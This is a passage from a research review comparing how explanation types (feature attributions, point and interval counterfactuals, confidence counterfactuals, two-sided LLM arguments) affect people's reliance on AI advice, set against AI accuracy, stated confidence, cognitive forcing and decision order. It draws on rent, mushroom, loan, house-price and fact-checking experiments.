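Most experiments so far have varied only the explanation. They can show whether one kind of explanation works better than another, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter. Sceptics expect the difference to be smaller than the effects of the task, the quality of the advice and its timing. A few experiments varied one of these factors along with the explanation, so the two effects can be compared within one group of people.

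### Advice to raise or lower a rent

In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues asked people to imagine subletting six apartments. They told participants that a lower price would make it easier to find a tenant and a higher one would bring more profit. Participants set a price for each apartment, saw an AI's price, and then chose a final price.

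A control group saw only the AI's price for an apartment. A second group also read which features the price was based on, and a third also read a counterfactual explanation of how different features would have changed the price. All the explanations were text, so the result does not reflect a difference between charts and text.

There was no real model. A program took each participant's own first figure and moved it by a random 10–20%, upwards for three apartments and downwards for the other three. Someone who started at $1,000 might see $1,170 or $830. The researchers measured reliance by weight of advice, the share of the distance to the AI's figure that a person moves:

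| | No explanation | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to raise the price | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Advice to lower the price | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Across all the advice, there were no significant differences between counterfactuals, feature importance and no explanation. A chart of the results suggested that explanations mattered only when the AI recommended a lower price, so the researchers then analysed the data separately for each direction of advice. When the advice was to lower the price, people who saw counterfactuals moved significantly further than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.02), but not significantly further than people who saw feature importance.

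A split made after seeing the data gives weak evidence. With two halves and three comparisons in each, one p-value of 0.02 would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The researchers had also excluded more than half of the 798 people who finished the survey. Most had failed a check question, but 72 were excluded for an extreme weight of advice, and excluding people based on the outcome measure can shift a small difference in either direction.

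Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the direction of the advice mattered more than the explanation. They suggest this was due to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. On this account, advice to charge more made people worry about finding no tenant.

The averages only partly fit this. People without an explanation gave advice in both directions the same weight, 0.69, although they probably feared an empty apartment as much as anyone else. The direction of the advice mattered only for people who saw an explanation. An explanation may persuade people more easily when the advice already feels safe.

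The AI's advice was random and gave participants no new information about the apartment, so relying on it more was not an improvement. If the counterfactuals had any effect, they drew participants further towards a meaningless number. Participants' confidence that the AI could price apartments accurately rose slightly during the task, from about 7.2 to 7.6 on a ten-point scale. Their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the three groups.

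### A good AI and a poor one

The rent experiment could not show how people respond to the quality of advice, but de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied that quality in *AI Trust*. They recruited 215 people to play a game and analysed data from 211 of them. Players decided whether to eat each of 12 mushrooms. An AI recommended eating or avoiding each one, and players learned after every decision whether they had chosen well.

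Everyone played twice, once with an AI that was right 96% of the time on test data and once with an AI that was right 60% of the time, because the researchers had reversed 30% of the labels in its training data. One group saw attributions from LIME, a second saw counterfactuals from DiCE, and a third saw only the recommendation. The researchers also varied the stakes. In the high-risk version, a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character, while in the low-risk version the character fell ill only after three.

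| | No explanation | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (0 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.98 | 4.60 |
| Followed the good AI | 84% | 93% | 84% |
| Followed the poor AI | 84% | 75% | 81% |

Attributions produced significantly higher trust ratings than counterfactuals, which did no better than no explanation. These ratings average eight questions about traits such as reliability and competence. The three groups did not differ significantly on a single question that asked directly about trust.

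The quality of the AI had a much larger effect on trust than the type of explanation did. Trust ratings averaged 5.34 for the good AI and 4.05 for the poor one. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.46 for the AI's performance and 0.033 for the type of explanation. Risk affected trust only when the AI was poor, where ratings fell from 4.41 in the low-risk game to 3.68 in the high-risk one. Risk had no significant effect on how often people followed the recommendations.

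Unlike the results so far, people's behaviour does not support the sceptics. People without explanations followed the good and the poor AI equally often, even though they got feedback after each mushroom. The gap between the two was 3 percentage points with counterfactuals and 18 with attributions. The interaction between explanation and AI performance had a larger effect on how often people followed the AI (partial eta squared 0.20) than performance itself did (0.16).

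de Brito Duarte and colleagues warn that explanations seem to lead to overreliance when an AI performs badly, because people who saw attributions rated even the poor AI as more trustworthy. Yet the same people followed it less than anyone else did. A researcher who had only handed out the questionnaire would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group was most at risk.

The experiment does not show whether people rejected the right recommendations, because the percentages measure agreement with all of an AI's advice, correct or not. If the poor AI was wrong about 40 mushrooms in every 100, someone who followed it 75 times must have accepted at least 15 wrong recommendations, and someone who followed it 84 times at least 24. Attributions left room for better decisions, but some of the additional recommendations people rejected may have been correct.

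The researchers think LIME let people see how uncertain the poor model was. The model's faults may also have been unusually easy to spot, because a model trained on reversed labels can learn to count a harmless feature as a danger sign, and an attribution would show that. Few models in real use go wrong this way.

### The AI's stated confidence

An AI can also display its uncertainty directly. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 study by Federico Cau and Lucio Davide Spano, compared the effects of a confidence score and several explanations. In the study, 288 people decided eight loan requests. One group worked without an AI, and a second saw an AI's recommendation, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all this plus one type of explanation: SHAP attributions, three DiCE counterfactuals, three similar past applications,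 or a rule.

The AI was right about five of the eight requests. Averaged over everyone who saw it, people followed its recommendations this often:

| Recommendation | AI's confidence | Number of requests | Followed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

High confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The explanations had much smaller effects. SHAP and counterfactuals had almost identical estimates, multiplying the odds of a correct decision by 1.4 and 1.5. Neither gain met the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing several hypotheses.

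However, confidence was not a reliable guide, since people followed 79% of the wrong recommendations that came with high confidence. The particular request also seems to have mattered a great deal. People followed the one uncertain wrong recommendation more often than the three uncertain right ones, for which acceptance ranged from 44% to 71%.

A follow-up analysis is more favourable to counterfactuals. Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions. But if the analysis uses wrong recommendations as the baseline, as the names of its terms imply, their coefficients suggest that counterfactuals clearly improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and hardly at all when it was right. Supporters of counterfactuals hope for this pattern, and Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar with diverse counterfactuals in their forecasting experiment. However, Cau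 and Spano's result is based on three loan requests and is one of many unplanned comparisons. Participants also found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) later combined part of these data with an experiment on choosing job candidates, for a total of 242 participants. It left out the counterfactuals and compared attributions for the individual case, such as SHAP, with "model-centric" explanations, which were rules in the loan task and summaries of the model's general behaviour in the hiring task. The results therefore don't show whether attributions or counterfactuals work better, but they do show how the effect of an explanation compares with that of confidence.

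When the AI was right, its confidence was the best predictor of whether people were right too. The fitted model implies that, in these cases, people given a rule or summary made the correct decision 49% of the time when the AI's confidence was low and 73% when it was high. Giving them an attribution instead raised the low-confidence figure to 59%. Both increases are weak evidence of better judgment, because anyone who agrees with a correct AI is correct.

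Cau and Spano also examined overreliance in the 133 decisions where the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. They divided people by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Attributions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. The researchers suggest that people with a high need for cognition may examine an explanation so thoroughly that they convince themselves the AI is right.

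This result is fragile. The p-value was 0.041, and the original loan study had found no significant effect of the trait on accuracy. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the overreliance rates reported in the text are between 11% and 28%, while the coefficients in the same paper imply rates between about 62% and 81% in the hiring task. The direction is the same in both. This evidence is too weak to justify a bank choosing explanations based on its loan officers' personalities.

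### Explanations for an AI no better than its users

These results extend an influential finding about attributions and confidence. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted that in each of eight earlier experiments with an AI that explained itself, the AI would have done better alone than people did working with it. Agreeing with the AI more often would therefore have improved people's results.

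They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as its users. In two tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam, where the AI was right 65% of the time. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually words that LIME had highlighted, and for the exam it was a short argument written by a person.

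People with an AI did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights for the predicted answer.

Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the average combines a benefit when the recommendation was right with a harm when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tested better explanations, replacing LIME's highlights with phrases that a person had chosen for the same reviews, but accuracy did not change significantly.

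Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and the researchers suspect that people learned to ignore the AI after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes. So the same highlights had opposite effects on two tasks that differed only in the kind of product reviewed.

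Bansal and colleagues did not test counterfactuals. The most similar explanation they tested highlighted the words supporting the opposite answer as well as those supporting the recommended one, which is somewhat like giving the case against a recommendation. In a pilot study, people who saw both sets of highlights were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw only one set, but they also gained less when the advice was right. In the main experiment, the two versions led to similar accuracy.

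### Making people think before they accept advice

If people accept explanations too readily, designers can change how people encounter them rather than what they contain. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took this approach from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses. These steps, known as cognitive forcing, interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. The researchers suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI, and that the mere presence of explanations may make it seem competent.

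The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with scores for carbohydrates saved and similarity of flavour. It was wrong for a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise their main source of carbohydrates.

Some people saw the suggestion and the explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The three designs had similar effects, so the researchers combined them:

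| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the number of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did far worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals. Because they made up three-quarters of the total, this small loss cancelled most of the large gain on the others.

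The effect was also weaker on the whole task, which required choosing the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to remove. Overreliance there fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People did not much like the designs that forced them to think, and found them more complex. People who trusted or liked the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A bank that let its staff choose the interface could therefore end up with the one that protected them least from wrong advice.

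Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, and report that forcing helped high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, high scorers' correct answers on the whole task rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups gained about 20 points on choosing which ingredient to remove. Given these results and Cau and Spano's, it is hard to say whom a given design will help.

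### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Of the three forcing designs, having people decide first matters most here because many experiments on explanations use it to measure reliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested it separately in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for every student and was wrong about four.

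Half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, while the other half made their own prediction first and could then revise it. Within each half, some people also saw an attribution that listed the three most relevant facts about the student and highlighted them in the record.

Deciding first made overreliance worse, multiplying the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 1.6 (p = 0.001). Spillner and colleagues call this surprising, because participants who cared little about the task could have kept their first answer. Instead, people who had already spent time on a case seemed more open to the AI's view. Attributions had no significant effect on reliance, whichever order people worked in.

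This contradicts the result for meals, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the photographs, people could see an ingredient that was missing from the AI's list, and they were more likely to notice it if they had already looked for the answer themselves. The students' records contained strong clues, such as grades and exams passed, but participants found them hard to interpret. Those who decided first were right only 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction. Someone who decides first may only discover how unsure they are, and then welcome a second opinion. A loan officer with a difficult application could be in a similar position.

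Other evidence supports this emphasis on checking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a set of five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites an experiment in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. People can't check such a judgement against the outcome when they make it. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give to language models in decisions, also notes findings that cognitive forcing can worsen people's bias towards automated advice.

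The contradiction could also have other causes. Buçinca and colleagues offered a prize to the best performers, and everyone who had an AI in their experiment also saw an explanation. The result for students depends on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for every participant. Earlier research does not resolve the contradiction. Spillner and colleagues describe one study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they decided first, and another in which deciding first led to better performance than seeing the advice and an explanation together.

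The order also changed how explanations affected people's reported trust in the AI. Among people who decided first, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with attributions and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction straight away, it was 3.09 with attributions and 3.25 without. Two experiments that each used only one of these orders would have reached opposite conclusions about whether attributions raise or lower trust.

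### Comparing the sizes

Three of these experiments included both attributions and counterfactuals, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between the choice of explanation and something else:

| Task and measure | Attribution compared with counterfactual | Other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Rents: weight of advice | 0.02 | 0.05 for the direction of the advice |
| Mushrooms: trust, 0 to 7 | 0.38 | 1.29 for a good or poor AI |
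| Mushrooms: following the AI | 9 points with the good AI, 6 in the opposite direction with the poor one | 7 points for a good or poor AI |
| Loans: multiplied odds | 1.05 for a correct decision | 3.4 for following the AI, from high confidence |

In three of the four rows, the choice of explanation had at most half the effect of the other factor. The loan row is the least exact comparison because one figure measures correct decisions and the other measures agreement. The table omits cognitive forcing and decision order because neither experiment included counterfactuals. Both had substantial effects on overreliance, but in opposite directions, so a designer cannot count on either to help.

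The size of an effect depends partly on how much the researchers varied each factor. They compared an AI that was right 96% of the time with one that was right 60% of the time, and a gap between 80% and 75% would probably have changed trust much less. But the explanations were ordinary outputs of LIME, SHAP and DiCE. Comparing a very good counterfactual with a very bad attribution might have shown a bigger difference.

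The factors also differ in whether they should affect reliance. People should trust a good AI more than a poor one, so a large effect of AI quality is a sign that they are paying attention, and an explanation is useful if it makes that effect larger. By this standard, attributions had an advantage in the mushroom experiment, because only they led people to treat the two AIs very differently. The direction of a price recommendation, however, does not indicate whether the advice is good.

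The confidence score may well influence a loan officer more than anything else on the screen. In the loan experiment, it changed people's decisions far more than SHAP or DiCE did, and it misled them when the score was high but the AI was wrong. A more accurate score would help only if officers used it well, but an error in it could outweigh any benefit from choosing the better explanation.

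## Whether better-designed counterfactuals change the result

These comparisons used the ordinary output of standard explanation software. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study complained that some of DiCE's counterfactuals were far-fetched, so supporters can argue that the weak results come from badly chosen counterfactuals and not from the idea itself. If so, better counterfactuals should lead to better decisions.

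### Closeness, few changes and plausibility

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by properties that a computer can calculate. Proximity is how little the inputs change in total, sparsity is how few of them change, and plausibility is how closely the altered case resembles real ones. These properties can conflict. For the rejected applicant who earns $40,000, has missed two payments and owes $20,000, the nearest counterfactual changes both the missed payments and the income. Raising the income to $56,000 changes only one input, but the total change is larger. A search for plausible cases might return neither counterfactual if few real applicants resemble them.

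*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such properties match people's idea of a good explanation. The researchers generated 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 of them on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers compared these ratings with seven standard metrics, including the number of changed features, the total size of the changes and the distance to the most similar cases in the training data.

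Six of the seven metrics had almost no correlation with the overall rating. The exception was the "trust score", which measures whether the altered case is closer to real cases in its new class than to cases in any other class. It does not measure people's trust. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation.

Results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, none was significant. (The direction is uncertain. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it. If lower numbers still meant better explanations,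 both preferences would be the other way round, but the two datasets would still disagree.)

Combining the metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of predictive model, and on average the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating. In the heart disease example they examine most closely, the best combination accounted for a third of the variation in satisfaction. That result is probably partly due to luck, since it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

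With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so some metrics may still predict ratings moderately well. But people's ratings of explanations have been a poor guide to their decisions, so even a metric that predicted ratings perfectly might not predict whether an explanation helps people decide. A developer could improve a counterfactual generator's scores on every standard metric without helping a loan officer make better decisions.

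It isn't clear that plausible counterfactuals teach people more. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

### Ranges instead of single values

Another way to improve a counterfactual is to give more information. A point counterfactual for the rejected applicant might be one missed payment and an income of $44,000, with the debt still at $20,000. An interval counterfactual might be one missed payment, an income between $44,000 and $60,000, and a debt between $10,000 and $20,000. The least favourable combination in those ranges, the lowest income with the highest debt, scores exactly 1.0, so every combination leads to approval.

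The model would approve many applicants who fall outside the ranges, because the ranges include only values that work in every combination. For example, an applicant with one missed payment, an income of $43,000 and a debt of $10,000 would score 1.25 and be approved. The ends of the ranges are therefore easy to misread, and a loan officer could mistake the low end of the income range, $44,000, for the minimum income needed for approval.

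VanNostrand and colleagues compared the two types with 252 people who played rejected loan applicants. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Participants saw either point or interval counterfactuals as a table, sentences or number lines. They then answered 12 questions about which change would lead to approval, whether the model would approve a new application, and which input of an approved application was closest to causing a rejection.

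People with interval counterfactuals answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people with point counterfactuals. Someone guessing at random would have got about 4.3. People with intervals also felt they understood the system better, gave more confident answers and trusted the algorithm more. Showing the counterfactuals as number lines rather than sentences made no significant difference to understanding, though people took about six minutes instead of eight.

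Participants' comments suggest why the ranges helped. With intervals, 59 of 127 people described checking whether an application's values fell within the ranges. With points, 45 of 125 judged by how close an application was to the suggested values. Judging by closeness is unreliable because a nearby application can fall on the wrong side of the threshold while a more distant one is approved.

The difference is much larger than most of the effects in the reliance experiments, but people could see the explanation while they answered each question, and the researchers built the questions from it. To test whether people knew which input was closest to causing a rejection, for example, they made an application with every value inside its range, then moved one value close to the end of its range. People given intervals could read the answer off the screen, while people given points didn't have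 the information they needed. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactual points improved understanding more than one did, so part of the interval's advantage may come from containing more information.

An applicant could use that information to reapply, but nobody in this experiment had to judge whether a rejection was right.

Some participants did begin to question the model. Sixty-nine of the 252 were confused about why it suggested certain values, some of which involved earning less or borrowing more. One wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". Supporters of counterfactuals would want a loan officer to react this way when the model is wrong. But VanNostrand and colleagues point out that a strange criterion may have a sensible explanation. For instance, a bank might reject a small loan because it would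 not be profitable. An officer who overruled the model whenever its criteria looked odd would also reject some good recommendations.

### House prices with points and ranges

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* did not include a group without explanations or a group with attributions. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues included both when they asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw SHAP feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a price €50,000 lower.

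Participants went through three stages. They first saw 20 houses with the AI's price and the explanation, estimated each true price and then learned what it was. For the next 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without first seeing the AI's price or an explanation. For the last 30, they chose whether to set the price themselves or let the AI set it.

The table shows how each explanation changed people's errors in the first stage, compared with no explanation. The effects are on a standardised scale, and negative numbers mean smaller errors:

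| Explanation | Effect on price error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Only intervals were significantly better than no explanation, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and points produced three-quarters of the improvement that intervals did. The table therefore doesn't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. The p-values imply that each effect has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference of 0.041 between intervals and points could easily be due to chance. With the same standard error, the p-value for intervals would be about 0.02, slightly above the stricter threshold usually used for three comparisons.

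Röber and colleagues treat smaller price errors as a sign that people understood the model better. But in the second stage, when the AI's price was no longer on the screen, no group was significantly better than another at estimating the true price or predicting the AI's price. If intervals had taught people how the model worked, some of that knowledge should have helped them in this stage.

A simpler explanation is that intervals made people move closer to the AI's price in the first stage. Because the AI was fairly accurate, this would have reduced their errors even if they had learned nothing about the model. Participants did not give an estimate before seeing the AI's price, so nobody can check this by calculating their weight of advice.

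The intervals may also have been too narrow to show what the method can do. Röber and colleagues fixed the width of each interval at about a tenth of the feature's full range, so its ends did not show how far the feature could change before the AI's answer changed. Participants in the loan experiment relied on the ends of the intervals to find the most sensitive input. With wider intervals, people might have learned more about house prices too.

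### Whether the extra reliance was warranted

In the third stage, people who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation (β = 3.989, p < 0.01), but the other two groups did not. Taken literally, the coefficient means that seeing intervals multiplied a person's odds of choosing the AI by about 54. Estimates this large can appear when many participants almost always make the same choice, so the figure does not reliably show how much a typical person's behaviour changed.

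The groups did not differ significantly on the half of the houses where three of the ten features were hidden. Every group chose the AI for most of these houses. People who lack some of the information have a good reason to defer to an AI, whatever explanations they have seen.

Relying on the AI more was probably better on average. In all four groups, people tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves than when they left it to the AI. By Guo and colleagues' standard, someone who couldn't tell which houses the AI would misprice should have left every price to the AI. Intervals may therefore have reduced the loss from relying on a good system too rarely.

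The comparison of errors is imperfect because participants decided which houses to price themselves and may have kept the unusual ones. More importantly, they chose before seeing the AI's price, so they could not reject one that looked wrong. The experiment therefore measured trust in the system as a whole, whereas a loan officer who sees "reject" and an explanation has to decide whether to follow that particular recommendation.

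Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to vary the AI's accuracy to find out whether the added trust was warranted. The mushroom game, in which de Brito Duarte and colleagues gave everyone both a good AI and a poor one, would be a suitable model for that experiment. If people who saw intervals also chose the poor AI more often, the intervals would just be more persuasive. Until someone runs that test, the result only supports using intervals to increase reliance on a good AI, and a bank also needs to know whether they increase reliance on a poor one.

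### Counterfactuals of the model's confidence

A counterfactual can also explain a model's confidence. This may be more useful than explaining its prediction, since the AI's stated confidence influenced people's loan decisions much more than SHAP or DiCE did. In *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) proposed looking for changes that would raise or lower the model's confidence without changing its prediction.

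Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, express the search as:

minimise over x′: d(x, x′) + |U(x′) − T|

Here d is the distance from the original case, scaled by the median absolute deviation as in Wachter and colleagues' method. U(x′) is the model's confidence in the altered case, and T is a confidence threshold that the user chooses. The search accepts only altered cases whose confidence is past T in the desired direction and whose prediction is unchanged.

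For a yes/no prediction, they define confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two answers:

U = |2P − 1|

where P is the probability of either answer. The confidence is 0 when the model considers both answers equally likely and 1 when it is certain.

Suppose the loan model converts its score into a probability of approval as follows:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))

The rejected applicant's score of 0.2 gives a 31% probability of approval, so the model's confidence in the rejection is 38%. The officer asks what would lower that confidence below 15%. The nearest counterfactual is one missed payment instead of two. The score would then be 0.8, the probability of approval 45% and the confidence 10%.

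The model would still recommend rejection, so an ordinary counterfactual search would not return this change on its own. But the change could be very useful to an officer who suspects that one of the missed payments was recorded by mistake. If the officer is right, the rejection is close to a toss-up, and other evidence in the file should probably decide the case.

In an example from the 2023 paper, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If the person were a manager, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. Under the formula above, a confidence of 57.8% means the model gives its answer a probability of 78.9%, so someone who took 57.8% as the chance that the prediction was right would trust it too little.

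The two papers describe the same two experiments, which had 180 participants between them. One experiment used predictions of income, and the other used predictions of whether employees would leave a company. In each of ten questions, participants saw three people who had received the same prediction and chose the person whose prediction the model would be most confident in. A control group saw no explanations, a second group saw counterfactuals in a table, and a third saw graphs of how the model's confidence changed as one feature varied. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, and participants could say that they didn't have enough information.

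Both kinds of explanation led to significantly higher scores than no explanation, and to higher ratings of trust. Scores did not differ significantly between tables and graphs. As in the loan study with intervals, however, people could sometimes read the answer from the explanation. One published example question is about a service worker, a manager and a skilled specialist, and the explanation lists the model's confidence for those same three occupations. The control group saw no confidence scores.

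Some participants' written reasons show limited understanding. In one question, three employees had daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, and the model was more confident that someone would leave when the rate was lower. One participant matched cases instead of noticing this trend, choosing 247 because it was closest to an example with a rate of 400. Graphs made trends easier to see, but some people would not extend a trend beyond the graph's range.

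Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions to future work. A counterfactual of confidence could help an officer find the inputs that make a case uncertain. But if the model is confident and wrong, the counterfactual explains where the confidence comes from without revealing that it is misplaced. People in Cau and Spano's loan experiment already followed most of the wrong recommendations that came with high confidence, and an explanation that made the confidence seem reasonable could lead them to follow even more.

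### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can easily produce another kind of contrastive explanation, which gives reasons both for and against an answer. For the loan applicant, it might list the missed payments as a reason to reject the loan and the steady income as a reason to approve it.

These two-sided explanations give reasons for each answer without changing the inputs, so they are not counterfactuals in Wachter and colleagues' sense, which describe what the model would do with different inputs. The reasons may be false, and they may have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction, but they concern whether the answer is right, which is what the officer needs to judge.

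Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided explanations with ChatGPT. They recruited 80 people, divided them among five conditions and asked each person to judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, others saw its arguments for and against the claim, and others saw passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, depending on whether that verdict was right:

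| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Two-sided explanations greatly reduced the harm from wrong verdicts, raising accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they also removed much of the benefit of right ones, lowering accuracy by 14 points. They would therefore be better overall than one-sided explanations only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. It was right 78% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of about 69% with two-sided explanations and 74% with one-sided ones. Two-sided explanations were not significantly better than the Wikipedia passages either, though people read one-sided explanations much faster than the passages.

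People in the experiment who saw both arguments did not see a separate verdict from ChatGPT, so their lower reliance on wrong verdicts could come from the missing recommendation as much as from the argument against it. The design is closer to Miller's friend Prudence, who offers evidence on both sides and leaves the decision to the other person, than to a recommendation with a better explanation.

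In 42% of the reasons people gave in their comments, they compared the strength of the two sides. In another 27%, they noticed that both sides reached the same conclusion, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was assigned. That failure was a helpful clue that a more capable model might not provide. Even in 2023, ChatGPT could make a false claim convincing. In one case, it defended the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, simply repeating the ranking as support. The opposing argument correctly ranked Torre fifth, but someone who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which was right.

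### Two-sided explanations since 2025

Later research with language models confirms that ordinary, one-sided explanations can persuade people without informing them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided explanations while keeping the AI's answer on the screen. Each participant judged eight answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, of which four were right. The researchers chose high-school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were 25 people in each group:

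| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations, which argue both for and against an answer, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With these explanations, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did without an explanation. However, they accepted fewer answers of both kinds than people who saw only the argument for the answer, the same trade-off as in the ChatGPT experiment.

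The reasoning trace widened the gap between the two acceptance rates just as much, to 21 percentage points from about 6 with the answer alone. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The main difference is that people with the trace accepted more answers overall. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

The results also varied with how much people knew. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, accuracy was 64% with arguments on both sides and 47% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could answer immediately, accuracy was 62% with arguments on both sides and 80% with the answer alone. The second comparison probably rests on few judgments, because the researchers had chosen people who would find the problems hard. Still, it suggests that experienced loan officers might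 abandon a correct judgment after reading a fluent argument for the other side.

One-sided explanations do not always mislead people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school entrance exam with an AI's help. They got 72.5% right when a language model explained the answer, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the prediction and 55.5% when they saw explanations by experts. People also recovered from the AI's mistakes most often with the language model's explanations, though still less than half the time.

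By contrast, in Bansal and colleagues' experiment on the same kind of exam, showing people arguments written by a person did not significantly improve on showing them the AI's answer and confidence. The quality of the arguments may explain the difference. The task probably matters too, because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, as Fok and Weld recommend. A loan officer can check an argument's facts against the applicant's file, but an argument whose facts are all correct can still lead to the wrong prediction about repayment.
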